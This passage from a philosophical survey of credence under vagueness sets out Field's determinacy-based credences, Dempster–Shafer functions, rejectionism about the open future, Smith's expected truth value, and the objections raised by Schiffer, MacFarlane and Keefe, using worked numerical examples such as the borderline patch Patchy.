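P is only a device for obtaining Q and does not describe anything in the agent's mind. The propositions "determinately A", "determinately not-A" and "A is a gap" exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities sum to 1. By definition P(determinately A) is Q(A), and P(determinately not-A) is Q(not-A). Therefore

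Q(A) + Q(not-A) = 1 − P(A is a gap).

For Patchy, Q(A) = 0.2 and Q(not-A) = 0.1. These sum to 0.3 because P gives the remaining 0.7 to the gap. P is a classical probability function, so it must still divide that 0.7 between A and not-A, but how it does so has no effect on Q. If the agent were certain that Patchy was either clearly red or clearly orange, Q would agree with P on A and not-A and so behave like an ordinary probability function.

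"A or not A" is a theorem of classical logic, and Field's logic for "determinately" makes every theorem determinate. So Q(A or not-A) = 1, although the two disjuncts have credences of only 0.2 and 0.1.

These numbers also show where Field thinks the epistemicist's argument fails. The argument starts from "Patchy is red or not red", in which the agent has credence 1, and concludes that Patchy is either determinately red or determinately not red, in which she has credence 0.3. It relies on two conditionals: if Patchy is red, then Patchy is determinately red, and if Patchy is not red, then Patchy is determinately not red. If "if A then C" means "not A, or C", the premises entail the conclusion, so her credence that both conditionals hold can be at most 0.3. But people may hear the conditionals differently. On one well-known account, confidence in "if A then C" is the conditional credence in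 C given A, that is, Q(A and C)/Q(A). Her credence in "determinately A" given A is then 0.2/0.2 = 1, because Q(A) already counts only the determinate cases. On this reading the premises all sound right, but the argument is no longer valid.

### From addition to inequality

Field's construction preserves only half of inclusion–exclusion, the classical rule for disjunctions. If A is determinate or C is determinate, "A or C" is determinate too. The converse fails, as "Patchy is red or not red" shows. Hence

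P(determinately (A or C)) ≥ P(determinately A or determinately C).

Since P is classical, the right-hand side equals P(determinately A) + P(determinately C) − P(determinately A and determinately C). And A and C are both determinate exactly when "A and C" is. In terms of Q, this gives

Q(A or C) ≥ Q(A) + Q(C) − Q(A and C).

The same reasoning works for any number of propositions. For three it gives

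Q(A or C or E) ≥ Q(A) + Q(C) + Q(E) − Q(A and C) − Q(A and E) − Q(C and E) + Q(A and C and E).

The longer inequalities do not follow from the two-proposition one. Suppose an agent is certain that a patch is red, orange or brown, but has credence 0 in each colour and ½ in each of "red or orange", "red or brown" and "orange or brown". Every instance of the two-proposition inequality holds. But the three disjunctions overlap only in single colours, which have credence 0, so the three-proposition inequality requires a credence of at least 3 × ½ = 1.5 in "red, orange or brown".

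Functions that satisfy all these inequalities, and give 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, are Dempster–Shafer functions. Glenn Shafer developed the theory in the 1970s for reasoning about evidence, not vagueness. As Dietz explains in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, an ordinary probability function spreads a total weight of 1 over single possibilities, while a Dempster–Shafer function spreads it over sets of possibilities. It can put some of the weight on a large set without favouring any part of that set. The credence in a proposition is the total weight on the sets that entail it.

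In Patchy's case, a weight of 0.2 is on "red", 0.1 is on "not red", and 0.7 is on "red or not red" and nothing more specific. Only the first weight counts towards "Patchy is red", but all three count towards the disjunction. Field's Q always has this form. Each way the world might be contributes its probability to the strongest proposition that is determinately true there, which entails exactly the propositions that are determinately true there. So adding up the weights on propositions that entail C gives P(determinately C), which is Q(C).

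### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Field also assumes that if A is determinate, then it is determinate that A is determinate, which is the characteristic axiom of the system S4. The inequalities do not depend on this axiom, but without it there would be no reason to stop at Q. Suppose P gave 0.2 to "determinately A" but only 0.15 to "determinately determinately A". Anyone who rejects P(A) as too high to be the agent's credence, because it includes cases that are not determinate, could reject 0.2 for the same reason and replace it with 0.15. With the axiom, repeating the construction changes nothing.

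It follows that the agent has the same credence in "determinately A" as in A, which seems odd, since "determinately A" is the stronger claim. Field answers that she disbelieves the two to different degrees. If "borderline" has no borderline cases of its own, her credence in "Patchy is not red" is 0.1, but her credence in "Patchy is not determinately red" is 0.8. The rule may also be wrong for vague words, but anyone who rejects it can define a stronger operator that obeys it, "determinately, and determinately determinately, and so on without end".

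The rule still allows the word "borderline" to be vague. Field distinguishes four kinds of gap, and the 0.7 for Patchy might be spread over them as follows:

| Patchy's status | Probability | Is it determinate that Patchy is a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| determinately red | 0.2 | no |
| a gap, but not determinately short of being determinately red | 0.1 | no |
| determinately a gap | 0.4 | yes |
| a gap, but not determinately short of being determinately not red | 0.1 | no |
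| a gap, with neither end ruled out determinately | 0.1 | no |
| determinately not red | 0.1 | no |

Her credences in A and not-A are still 0.2 and 0.1. But Q("A is a gap") is only 0.4, because it is the probability that A is *determinately* a gap, while the probability under P that A is a gap is 0.7.

Dietz objects that this undermines Field's account of what it is to regard something as a gap. An agent who is certain that a patch belongs in the fourth row has credence 0 in its being red, 0 in its not being red, and 0 in its being a gap. An agent who is certain that it belongs in the third row has the same credences in red and not red, but credence 1 in its being a gap. So credences in A and not-A do not determine the credence that A is a gap. They would if whatever is not determinate were determinately not determinate, but then "borderline" would have no borderline cases, and Dietz finds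 that unacceptable. Dietz is right that the identity Field wanted fails, but a weaker one holds. The sum Q(A) + Q(not-A) always equals the credence that A is determinate, one way or the other, so the amount by which the sum falls short of 1 measures how far the agent is from being certain that A is determinate.

### Why Q and not P?

Dietz's more basic complaint is that Field gives no reason to think that Q, rather than P, represents the agent's beliefs. Field wants credences to depart from P whenever the agent thinks that A may be neither true nor false. But an opponent will say that the agent can think this and still have ordinary probabilities in A and not-A.

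Williams (2008), writing on the open future, gives two arguments that do not use P. One starts from accuracy. If belief aims at truth, credence in a proposition should be as close as possible to 1 when the proposition is true and to 0 when it isn't. If A is neither true nor false, then neither A nor not-A is true, so the best credence in each is 0.

The other argument concerns logic. Consider the sentence "A, but A is not true". If it were true, A would be both true and not true. So if valid arguments are those that preserve truth, the sentence is a contradiction and deserves credence 0. It follows from two premises, A and "A is not true". Williams assumes that doubt cannot grow in a valid argument: the amount by which the conclusion's credence falls short of 1 cannot exceed the total for the premises. Here the conclusion falls short by 1, so

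(1 − B(A)) + (1 − B(A is not true)) ≥ 1, and therefore B(A) ≤ 1 − B(A is not true).

The agent with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has credence 0.8 that "Patchy is red" is not true, so her credence in A can be at most 0.2. Her credence in A must also be at least 0.2, since A follows from "A is true". The same steps give exactly 0.1 for not-A. These are Field's numbers, derived in a different way.

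Someone who prefers a gap value of ½ will accept neither argument. She will say that a credence is accurate to the extent that it matches the proposition's value, which is ½ for a gap, and she will define a valid argument as one in which value never drops from premises to conclusion. When A is a gap, "A, but A is not true" then has value ½, so it is not a contradiction that deserves credence 0. Williams's arguments depend on the disputed assumption that a gap is no better to believe than a falsehood.

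### Giving up excluded middle

Field (1998), in *Re: LEM and determinate truth value*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, called his position a slight variant of supervaluationism. His construction of 2000 belongs to the same period and keeps excluded middle. By 2003 he had given up excluded middle, partly because it is hard to deny that there is any fact about whether Joe is rich while insisting that he is either rich or not. The liar paradox gave him a separate reason, since the principle that "S is true" is equivalent to S leads to contradiction unless one restricts excluded middle.

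The 2000 paper had already conceded that abandoning excluded middle removes the oddity of refusing to speculate about Joe. But it also listed as drawbacks that there are many weaker logics to choose from and that, if almost any word might be vague, one could hardly ever assume excluded middle, even in a theory of vagueness.

*Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* (2008), a blog post by Williams, describes the credences that go with the later view. The agent still has credence 0 in "A and not A", and the classical rule for disjunctions holds again, so B(A or not-A) = B(A) + B(not-A). For Patchy this is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, the value on the strong Kleene tables with g = 0. If she becomes certain that Patchy is a gap, her credences in A, not-A and "A or not-A" all fall to 0.

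Someone can have credence 0 in "Patchy is red or not red" without believing its negation. On the Kleene tables the negation is equivalent to "Patchy is not red, and Patchy is red", and she has credence 0 in that too. Field objected in 2000 that someone who declines to assert "Joe is rich or not rich" tells us only that she does not know whether the matter is determinate. We can use credences to distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy, since someone who thinks there is an answer but does not know it has credence 1 in the disjunction, while someone who is certain there is none has credence 0.

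The two versions also differ about whether a row of patches running from clear red to clear orange has a last red patch. Suppose the 40th and 41st patches are both borderline, and consider the claim that the 40th is the last red one. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, notes that such claims seem wild and that a theory assigning them middling confidence is hard to believe. A rejectionist has credence 0 in each of them. On the earlier version, she is still certain that some patch is the last red one, because classical logic guarantees it, whereas on the later version she has credence 0 in that too. The later version fits ordinary judgment better here, but it does so by changing the logic.

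### Coherence with a gap value of 0

In both versions the credences are weighted averages of evaluation functions, so both are coherent by the theorem that Steeger uses. For the earlier version, take each way the world might be, and let V give 1 to whatever is determinate there and 0 to everything else. Weighting these functions by P gives P(determinately C) for every C, which is Q(C). For the later version, use the Kleene tables with gaps set to 0. The evaluation functions for Patchy differ only in the last column:

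| | A | not-A | A or not-A (2000) | A or not-A (later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear red (0.2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| clear orange (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in between (0.7) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| weighted average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Each version is coherent only under its own payout rule. If a bet on "A or not A" pays £1 in every case, the agent with credence 0.3 will sell it for £0.30 and lose £0.70. If it pays nothing when Patchy is a gap, the agent with credence 1 will buy it for £1 and sell separate bets on A and not-A for £0.30 in total. Her winnings on the first bet always equal what she owes on the other two, so she also loses £0.70.

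Dietz raises the classical Dutch book against Field, but that argument assumes that either a bet on A or a bet on not-A must pay, and with g = 0 neither does when Patchy is in between. Dietz considers the reply that such bets are pointless because nothing will ever settle them, and answers that the same is true of any undecidable question, including those to which Field would apply ordinary probabilities. Field would do better to say that the bets are legitimate and pay only on determinate truth. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) shows that a betting argument for such credences is possible, by deriving Shafer's functions in a way that resembles the Dutch book theorem. But on the earlier version the agent accepts that Patchy is red or not red, so she has to explain why a bet that pays "if Patchy is red" and another that pays "if Patchy is not red" can both pay nothing.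 She has less to explain on the later version, where she does not accept the disjunction.

### The open future

Rejectionism is much harder to believe about the future. Suppose a passenger thinks the future is open, and so is certain that "I will catch the train this afternoon" is now neither true nor false. A rejectionist must say that her credence in this proposition should be 0, however reliable the trains are. But Santorio and Williams observe that the normal attitude to it is uncertainty, not complete disbelief, and that people could hardly plan without some confidence in such things.

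Williams makes the objection more precise. If an agent knows that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should be ½, not 0. Suppose someone offers her two bets on ten tosses of the coin. One pays £1 if every toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 if at least one lands tails. Their expected payouts are £1/1,024 and £1,023/1,024, so she should pay far more for the second. But if she has credence 0 in both outcomes, each bet has an expected payout of zero, and she has no reason to prefer one to the other.

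A rejectionist might say that people's attitude to the future is what Williams calls opining, rather than belief. Opinions would match known chances and guide action, while credences stayed at 0. Opinions might work like beliefs about a story, here the story that there is a single future. People could not hold whatever opinion they liked about the coin, just as they cannot think whatever they like about where Sherlock Holmes lived.

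Williams finds several difficulties with this. Our attitude to "The coin landed heads yesterday and will land heads tomorrow" would be half belief and half opinion. Someone may also think that the toss will take place tomorrow afternoon and that at lunchtime there will still be no fact about the result, which contradicts the story that there is only one future. The most serious difficulty is to explain what makes it true in the story that the coin lands heads. On David Lewis's account, something is true in a story if it would be true were the story told as known fact. But if there were a single future, nothing would favour heads over tails, so on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals "the coin would land heads" is false. On Robert Stalnaker's theory it is indeterminate, so the rejectionist again gives it credence 0. Williams concludes that if the future is indeterminate, it is better not to treat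 the indeterminacy as a truth-value gap.

One could also hold that nobody should believe the future is open. A positive credence in catching the train would then only reflect ignorance of a settled fact. Santorio and Williams accept that this would save rejectionism but call it a very strong claim.

None of these difficulties carries over directly to Patchy. There is no known chance that a borderline patch is red, and nobody needs to bet on it. Williams knows of no convincing argument against rejectionism for ordinary vague words, and facts about desire may even support it there. Suppose someone wants an apple and wonders about a pepple, a fruit halfway between an apple and a pear. Williams points out that if her credence that a pepple is an apple is 0, how much she likes pepples has no effect on how much she wants an apple. Dorothy Edgington thinks this is the right result.

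### Surviving the Cabinet

Personal identity can be vague too, and here a great deal may depend on it. In a story by Peter van Inwagen, a person named Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, which disrupts a life so severely that there is no determinate fact about whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Williams adds a broker, who offers Alpha a deal before she goes in. If she pays $100 now, giving up a party with her friends, Omega will receive $10,000. Alpha cares only about herself, and the outcomes have these values for her:

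| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose Alpha and Omega have 70 per cent of the psychological connections that normally hold between a person and her later self. If Alpha weights the columns by 0.7 and 0.3, investing is worth 70 − 30 = +40 and refusing is worth 7 − 27 = −20, so she should invest. Many people would find this reasonable.

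A rejectionist Alpha, certain that it is indeterminate whether she is Omega, has credence 0 in both columns. If she weights the values by her credences, both options come out at 0 and the calculation favors neither. She can instead divide the cases into "Alpha is determinately Omega" and "Alpha is not determinately Omega", and give the second the values in the right-hand column, since a selfish person gains nothing in that case. She has credence 1 in the second, so investing is worth −100 and refusing −90, and she will refuse, as she would if the Cabinet were certain to kill her. She would also refuse if the connection were 99 per cent, as long as it fell short of making her determinately Omega.

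A rejectionist can reply with Derek Parfit's view that psychological connections matter in survival and identity does not. Alpha could then invest because of her connections to Omega, without any confidence that she is Omega. Williams's case against credence 0 assumes that a self-interested person cares about being the one who benefits, so it is a weaker objection than the one about the future, where the rejectionist has to explain away every ordinary bet on a coin.

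### Is it really disbelief?

In classical probability, credence 0 in A brings credence 1 in not-A, but Field allows an agent to have credence 0 in both. So someone with credence 0 that Patchy is red need not be sure that Patchy is not red. Field suggests that one could distinguish these states by representing each as an interval from Q(A) to 1 − Q(not-A). The agent with credence 0.2 in A and 0.1 in not-A is in state [0.2, 0.9]. Someone certain that Patchy is clearly orange is in state [0, 0], and someone certain that Patchy is a gap is in state [0, 1].

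Santorio and Williams note that the interval notation can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the lower end gives the strength of belief, and the upper end only records how far the agent believes the negation. Every state [0, x] is then a state of minimal confidence, and Field is still a rejectionist. On the second, more common reading, [0, 1] is a form of agnosticism. It involves more confidence than [0, 0] and less than [1, 1], and it cannot be compared with a credence of exactly ½. Field would then not be a rejectionist, and their own argument from a principle about certainty to rejectionism would count against him. They prefer the first reading because it fits Field's use of single numbers and his remarks on logic and the liar.

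Agnosticism about Patchy is easier to accept than disbelief, but reading the state as agnosticism does little to help with the open future. An agent who is certain that both propositions are gaps is in state [0, 1] towards "the coin will land heads ten times in a row" and towards "it will land tails at least once". Because her state is the same for both, it cannot explain why she would pay almost nothing for a bet on the first and about £1 for a bet on the second.

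## Intermediate credence: matching the degree of truth

Someone who would pay almost nothing for a bet on ten heads in a row, and about £1 for a bet on at least one tail, needs different credences in the two propositions, even if both are now neither true nor false. One way to allow this is to give such propositions intermediate degrees of truth and match credence to degree of truth. Nicholas J. J. Smith has developed this idea in detail for vague words. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, Keefe (2016) sets out and argues against Smith's thesis that degree of belief is expected truth value.

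### Expected truth value

Smith holds that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, which reflect how close a thing is to being a clear case. In each world w, a proposition S has a degree of truth S(w), and the agent gives w a probability P(w). Her credence in S is then

B(S) = P(w₁) × S(w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × S(wₙ).

If "Patchy is red" is true to degree ½ whenever Patchy is in between, the gap value is ½, and the formula gives a credence of 0.2 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.55 in A and 0.1 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.45 in not-A.

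Assigning a single degree of truth to every in-between shade is a simplification. The agent might divide her 0.7 credence in those shades into 0.2 for shades on which A is true to degree ¾, 0.3 for degree ½ and 0.2 for degree ¼. These still contribute 0.35, so her credence in A is still 0.55. If she instead favoured the redder shades, giving 0.4 to degree ¾ and 0.3 to degree ½, her credence in A would rise to 0.65.

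Two special cases explain the appeal of the formula. If the agent knows that Patchy is not borderline, every degree of truth is 1 or 0 and her credence is an ordinary probability. If she sees Patchy in good light and knows its exact shade, only one term of the formula remains and her credence equals the degree of truth. Most cases involve both uncertainty about the facts and borderline status. In an example of Keefe's, Don is equally likely to have either of two heights, both borderline for "tall". If "Don is tall" is true to degree 0.4 at one height and 0.8 at the other, the credence that Don is tall should be 0.6.

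Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, gets the same figure for Patchy by a different method. Lawry uses Kleene's three statuses and gives each sentence a lower measure, the probability that it is absolutely true, and an upper measure, the probability that it is not absolutely false. For "Patchy is red" these are 0.2 and 0.9, the ends of Field's interval. Lawry defines the sentence's truth degree as their midpoint, 0.55. The midpoint gives each measure a weight of ½, as if a fair coin decided whether a bet on the sentence pays only when Patchy is clearly red or whenever Patchy is not clearly orange.

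### One credence for ignorance and vagueness

Smith adopts Ramsey's idea that a degree of belief is the strength of a tendency to act. Suppose someone meets a dog that is a borderline case of "dangerous", and she is also unsure how it will behave. Both the vagueness and her uncertainty affect what she does. But Smith argues that she cannot have both a strong and a weak tendency to act as if the dog is dangerous, since she cannot back away slowly and run off screaming at the same time. So the vagueness and her uncertainty must combine into one strength, which Smith identifies with the expected truth value of "the dog is dangerous".

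Vagueness can influence a choice even when the chooser isn't ignorant of anything. Someone picking a basketball player may want a tall one but have only two candidates, both borderline tall, whose exact heights she knows. She will probably prefer the man for whom "he is tall" is truer. A rejectionist has credence 0 that the first man is tall and credence 0 that the second is, so her credences give her no reason to choose between them.

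Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book on vagueness, links degrees of truth to the accuracy of credences. On Smith's view, an all-knowing agent would have credence k in a proposition that is true to degree k. Given this, the coherence theorem implies that credences are coherent only if they equal expected truth values. Williams points out, however, that the same degrees of truth allow a different ideal, on which an all-knowing agent might be disposed to judge a half-true proposition true half the time and false the other half. The mathematics of degrees does not rule out this conflict between two partial dispositions.

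Smith also relies on a Dutch book argument, despite holding that nobody should bet on a proposition that may be borderline, because nothing would ever decide the bet. Keefe explains that Smith has two kinds of bet in mind. An ordinary bet pays only if the proposition is true, while a bet in the argument pays a share of the stake equal to the proposition's degree of truth. Keefe replies that no one could settle the second kind in practice, so we can learn little from such bets about how people tend to act. An imaginary bookie who knows every degree of truth could settle them, which is enough to test coherence, but the test assumes the payout rule.

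### Two ways to assign the degrees

Smith's formula alone does not determine how confident the agent should be that Patchy is red and not red, because that also depends on how a compound sentence's degree of truth relates to those of its parts. Smith uses the truth-functional rules, on which a disjunction has the higher of its parts' degrees of truth and a conjunction has the lower.

David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington developed an alternative, which Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, combines with supervaluation. Lewis and Kamp wanted to explain comparisons such as "redder than" and modifiers such as "rather". Edgington wanted to solve the sorites paradox using degrees of closeness to truth, called verities, which obey rules like those of probability. In Williams's simplest version, a sentence's degree of truth is the share of acceptable lines on which it is true.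 If half the acceptable lines between red and not red put Patchy among the reds, "Patchy is red" has degree ½. But "Patchy is red or not red" has degree 1, and "Patchy is red and not red" has degree 0.

| | A | not-A | A and not-A | A or not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear red (0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| clear orange (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| in between (0.7), truth-functional | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| in between (0.7), share of lines | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
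| **credence, truth-functional** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| **credence, share of lines** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

Both sets of credences are weighted averages of their own evaluation functions, so both are coherent. The share-of-lines row for the in-between case is halfway between the rows for clear red and clear orange. An agent who uses the share-of-lines version therefore has classical probabilities, and they match those of an epistemicist who thinks Patchy has an even chance of being red if it is borderline. The two disagree only about what the extra 0.35 measures, which the epistemicist takes to be the chance of a hidden truth.

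Each agent can be made to lose money for certain if bets pay by the other's rules. If bets pay by share of lines, the truth-functional agent spends £0.35 on a bet on "A and not A" that can never pay. If they pay by the truth-functional rules, the other agent sells a £1 bet on "A and not A" for nothing and spends £0.35 on a £0.50 bet that Patchy is in between. When Patchy is in between, she collects £0.50 and owes £0.50, and otherwise neither bet pays, so she too loses £0.35 in every case.

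The open future strongly favours the second version. Williams suggests treating the possible histories of the world as the lines and measuring sets of them by objective chance. "All ten tosses will land heads" then has degree 1/1,024 and its negation has degree 1,023/1,024, so credences that match these degrees fit the agent's prices. On the truth-functional rules, if "the coin will land heads" has degree ½ for each toss, then "all ten tosses will land heads" and its negation also have degree ½, and an agent whose credences matched these degrees would pay £0.50 for either bet. This does not refute Smith's theory, which concerns vagueness, but it shows that the truth-functional rules cannot extend to every kind of gap.

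The share of acceptable lines is harder to measure for vague words. Counting works when there are finitely many lines, but it gives no ratio when there are infinitely many. Williams suggests that the measure might depend on how well different lines fit whatever fixes the word's meaning, and admits that any such proposal will be controversial.

### Confidence in a contradiction

Smith's agent has a credence of 0.35 that Patchy is red and not red because she gives 0.7 to the in-between case, where the contradiction is half true, and 0.7 × ½ = 0.35. She is certain that the contradiction is at most half true in every world, so she gives it no chance of being fully true. Most readers will balk at the 0.35, perhaps partly because they read it as a 35 per cent chance that the contradiction is true.

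Some evidence suggests that people tolerate borderline contradictions more than logicians do. Lawry describes an experiment in which David Ripley showed participants a circle at various distances from a square and asked how strongly they agreed that it "is near the square and it isn't near the square". The results were somewhat inconclusive, but participants seemed more willing to accept the sentence in borderline cases. This is weak support for a middling credence, because people may say "it is and it isn't" as an idiom for "it is borderline".

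To keep classical logic, Smith counts C as following from A if C is at least half true whenever A is more than half true. "A or not A" is never less than half true, so it counts as a logical truth. A contradiction is never more than half true, so it entails everything. Williams objects that logic is supposed to guide belief, so we should be certain of logical truths and have no confidence in contradictions. But by Smith's own formula, an agent who knows that A is half true should have credence ½ in both "A or not A" and "A and not A". Her credences are instead constrained by the "no drop" logic, on which excluded middle is not a logical truth. Smith therefore keeps classical logic but gives up its usual role in regulating belief.

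MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* adapts another example from Keefe, which doesn't depend on objecting to contradictions. Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline tall. "Tall" is true of Tek to degree 0.5 and of Tim to degree 0.4. "Tim and Tek are both tall" then has degree 0.4. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" also has degree 0.4, because "Tek is not tall" has degree 0.5. If confidence should match degree of truth, someone who knows their heights should be as confident that only the shorter man is tall as that both are, which is hard to believe. On the share-of-lines version, the first proposition still gets 0.4 but the second gets 0, because any line that counts Tim as tall also counts Tek as tall. Williams prefers that version because it gives no confidence to contradictions.

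### A fair coin and a borderline patch

Both versions give credence ½ to "Patchy is red" when Patchy is known to be exactly in between, and ½ to "this fair coin landed heads" when nobody has looked. The two states of mind seem different, because looking at the coin would settle the question, while there is nothing more to find out about Patchy.

Stephen Schiffer, in *The Things We Mean* (2003), concludes that there are two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief obeys the laws of probability, while in vagueness-related partial belief one feels pulled both ways without being ignorant of anything. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the contrast with a parade of soldiers, each shorter than the last. A spectator becomes less confident that the men going by are tall, but does not think she is missing some hidden fact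 about their tallness. It would be odd for her to say that the later men are less *likely* to be tall, but not that they are less likely to be over 5 feet 10.

Schiffer's main evidence comes from conjunctions. Tom loses his hair one strand at a time and gains a little fat with each strand lost, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. Suppose an observer has confidence 0.6 that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, she should have confidence 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both. But if she is inclined to degree 0.6 to call him fat and to degree 0.6 to call him bald, it seems reasonable for her to be just as inclined to call him fat and bald. Schiffer therefore holds that vagueness-related belief follows the truth-functional rules for "and", "or" and "not".

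This is a difficulty for the share-of-lines version. If the lines for "fat" and "bald" vary independently, "Tom is fat and bald" has degree 0.36, and a conjunction of ten such descriptions has a degree below 0.01. If instead the lines vary together, because a speaker who is strict about one word is strict about the other, the conjunction keeps its 0.6, but "Tom is bald and not fat" gets 0, which is no better. Any assignment that follows classical probability must divide the 0.6 for "bald" between "bald and fat" and "bald and not fat", whereas Schiffer's rules give 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second.

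So the truth-functional rules fit the judgment about Tom but not the one about Tim and Tek, and the share-of-lines version does the reverse. The judgment about Tim and Tek is firmer, because it follows from what "tall" and "taller" mean. Someone who calls Tom fat and bald may mean only that the description fits him about as well as either word alone.

### MacFarlane on Schiffer

Schiffer uses vagueness-related belief to explain what a borderline case is. Roughly, a proposition is indeterminate if someone ideally placed to judge it could have this attitude towards it. Wright poses a dilemma. If the vagueness of "bald" causes this kind of belief, the belief is an effect of vagueness and can't be what vagueness consists in. If it doesn't, people could in principle have the attitude towards anything. For example, a neurological disorder might give someone a vagueness-related belief that it will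 snow tomorrow.

MacFarlane finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling, but they are hard to distinguish. Schiffer cannot describe vagueness-related belief as the attitude we have when we think there is no determinate fact, because vagueness-related belief is meant to explain indeterminacy. He has to distinguish the two kinds by the rules they obey, so those rules must be clear and consistent. His basic law is that an agent's standard and vagueness-related degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation must together sum to 1. MacFarlane shows that the rules for combining propositions can violate this law.

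In MacFarlane's example, John is unsure how many hairs Frank has. He gives credence 0.2 to Frank having none, which would make him clearly bald, and 0.2 to his having 5,000, which would make him clearly not bald. He also gives 0.3 to each of two borderline numbers, at which his vagueness-related belief that Frank is bald would be 0.5 and 0.8. Averaged over the possibilities, this belief is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39. John is also unsure of Mary's height. He gives 0.3 to her being clearly tall, 0.3 to her being clearly not tall, and 0.2 to each of two heights at which his vagueness-related belief that she is tall would be 0.5 and 0.8.

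| | standard, for | standard, against | vagueness-related, for | vagueness-related, against | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Mary is tall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1 |
| both, by Schiffer's rules | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| both, case by case | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 1 |

In the third row, the standard beliefs combine by multiplication and the vagueness-related ones by taking the lower or the higher number, which leaves the sum 0.03 short of 1. The error comes from averaging before combining. The last row applies the truth-functional rule to each pairing of a hair count with a height and then averages the results, so the sum is 1, as the law requires.

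This repair brings Schiffer's theory very close to Smith's. Adding the two "for" columns gives 0.367, which is Smith's expected truth value for the conjunction. The columns only separate the contribution of clear cases from that of borderline ones. But the repair does not solve the problem with Tim and Tek, because the truth-functional rules still apply within each case.

### A profile instead of a number

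As Williams notes, MacFarlane's *Fuzzy Epistemicism* (2010) represents the agent's state by a graph instead of a single credence. One such graph plots, for each degree x, her confidence that the proposition is true at least to degree x. For the unseen coin, the graph is flat at ½, since heads is either wholly true or wholly false. For a patch known to be exactly in between, it stays at 1 up to degree ½ and then falls to 0. For Patchy, glimpsed in poor light, it is 0.9 up to degree ½ and 0.2 beyond it.

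The area under each graph is the expected truth value: ½ for the coin, ½ for the known patch, and 0.9 × ½ + 0.2 × ½ = 0.55 for Patchy. So Smith's number summarizes the graph, and the difference between ignorance and vagueness lies in the graph's shape. This answers the complaint that ½ hides the difference, but it means that beliefs can't always be ranked by confidence. The graphs for the coin and the known patch have equal areas but cross, so neither state is simply more confident than the other.

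### Keefe's objection

Keefe argues that a theory of credence should not be based on degrees of truth. In one example, Bob and Cam are looking at Tek, who is borderline tall, and both know his exact height. Bob uses "tall" more generously than Cam and would draw the boundary lower if forced to draw one. It is natural to say that Bob is more confident that Tek is tall. But Smith's formula gives them the same credence, because their evidence leaves only one world open, and "Tek is tall" has a single degree of truth in that world.

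One reply is that the classical theory also uses objective truth values, since each world makes a proposition true or false whatever anyone thinks. Keefe answers that people can still differ on the classical theory, because they can assign different probabilities to the worlds. But if Bob and Cam agree on all the facts about Tek, Smith's formula gives them the same degrees of belief about Tek.

Smith could say that the formula states what their credences ought to be, and that at least one of them has misjudged the degree. The classical theory likewise says that someone who knows the truth should be certain of it, even if some people are not. Keefe doubts the formula's value even as an idealisation, because the number alone would not tell an agent what to do. By Smith's own account, a credence of ½ in heads can justify taking a bet at the right odds, but a credence of ½ due to vagueness should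 lead the agent to refuse one.

A better reply is that Bob and Cam can be uncertain about the degree itself. Lawry distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about what words mean, and applies probability to both. If Bob's expected degree of truth for "Tek is tall" is 0.6 and Cam's is 0.4, the formula gives them those credences. But this requires the sentence to have an exact degree of truth that they could be wrong about, much as epistemicism requires an exact last red shade. Smith would not accept this. According to Williams, Smith thinks that a vague language has many acceptable interpretations, which assign different degrees, and that there is no fact about which is right, so there would be no single correct degree for Bob and Cam to be uncertain about.

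Keefe also doubts that a tendency to act has a single strength. In a case adapted from Edgington, someone wants coffee but has no inclination to drink a borderline mixture of coffee and tea, however close it is to coffee. One could say that she wants something that is definitely coffee, but other people's interest may fall steeply without vanishing, which fits neither a desire for coffee nor a desire for something that is definitely coffee. Smith prefers cases where the rule is "the taller the better", but there the agent needs only beliefs about who is taller, not a credence that either man is tall. Comparing cases that involve different words is harder still. Keefe doubts that someone who wants a red ball and a big rabbit equally could sensibly choose between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit.

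*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) makes a related objection to Smith, with an example in which two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief decide differently. The coffee drinker shows how this might happen. If she is offered one cup that is equally likely to hold coffee or tea, and another that holds a half-and-half mixture, her credence in "this is coffee" is ½ for both, but she may well take the first and refuse the second. She is not irrational, since she can treat the mixture as an outcome of its own and weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. But then the probabilities of the outcomes guide her choice, and her combined credence in "this is coffee" plays no part in it. MacFarlane's graph would keep the information she uses.

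Keefe concludes that we should not expect any theory of vagueness to give a single account of what people think about borderline cases. A supervaluationist can use the share of acceptable lines to model someone's attitude where that helps, without supposing that she has such a number in mind. When asked whether a borderline man is tall, people may say that they don't know, that he neither is nor isn't, or that he is tallish. In Keefe's view, some of them partly believe that he is tall, a few perhaps to a fairly exact degree, but others have no degree of belief about it.

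## No credence: withholding belief and partial evaluation functions

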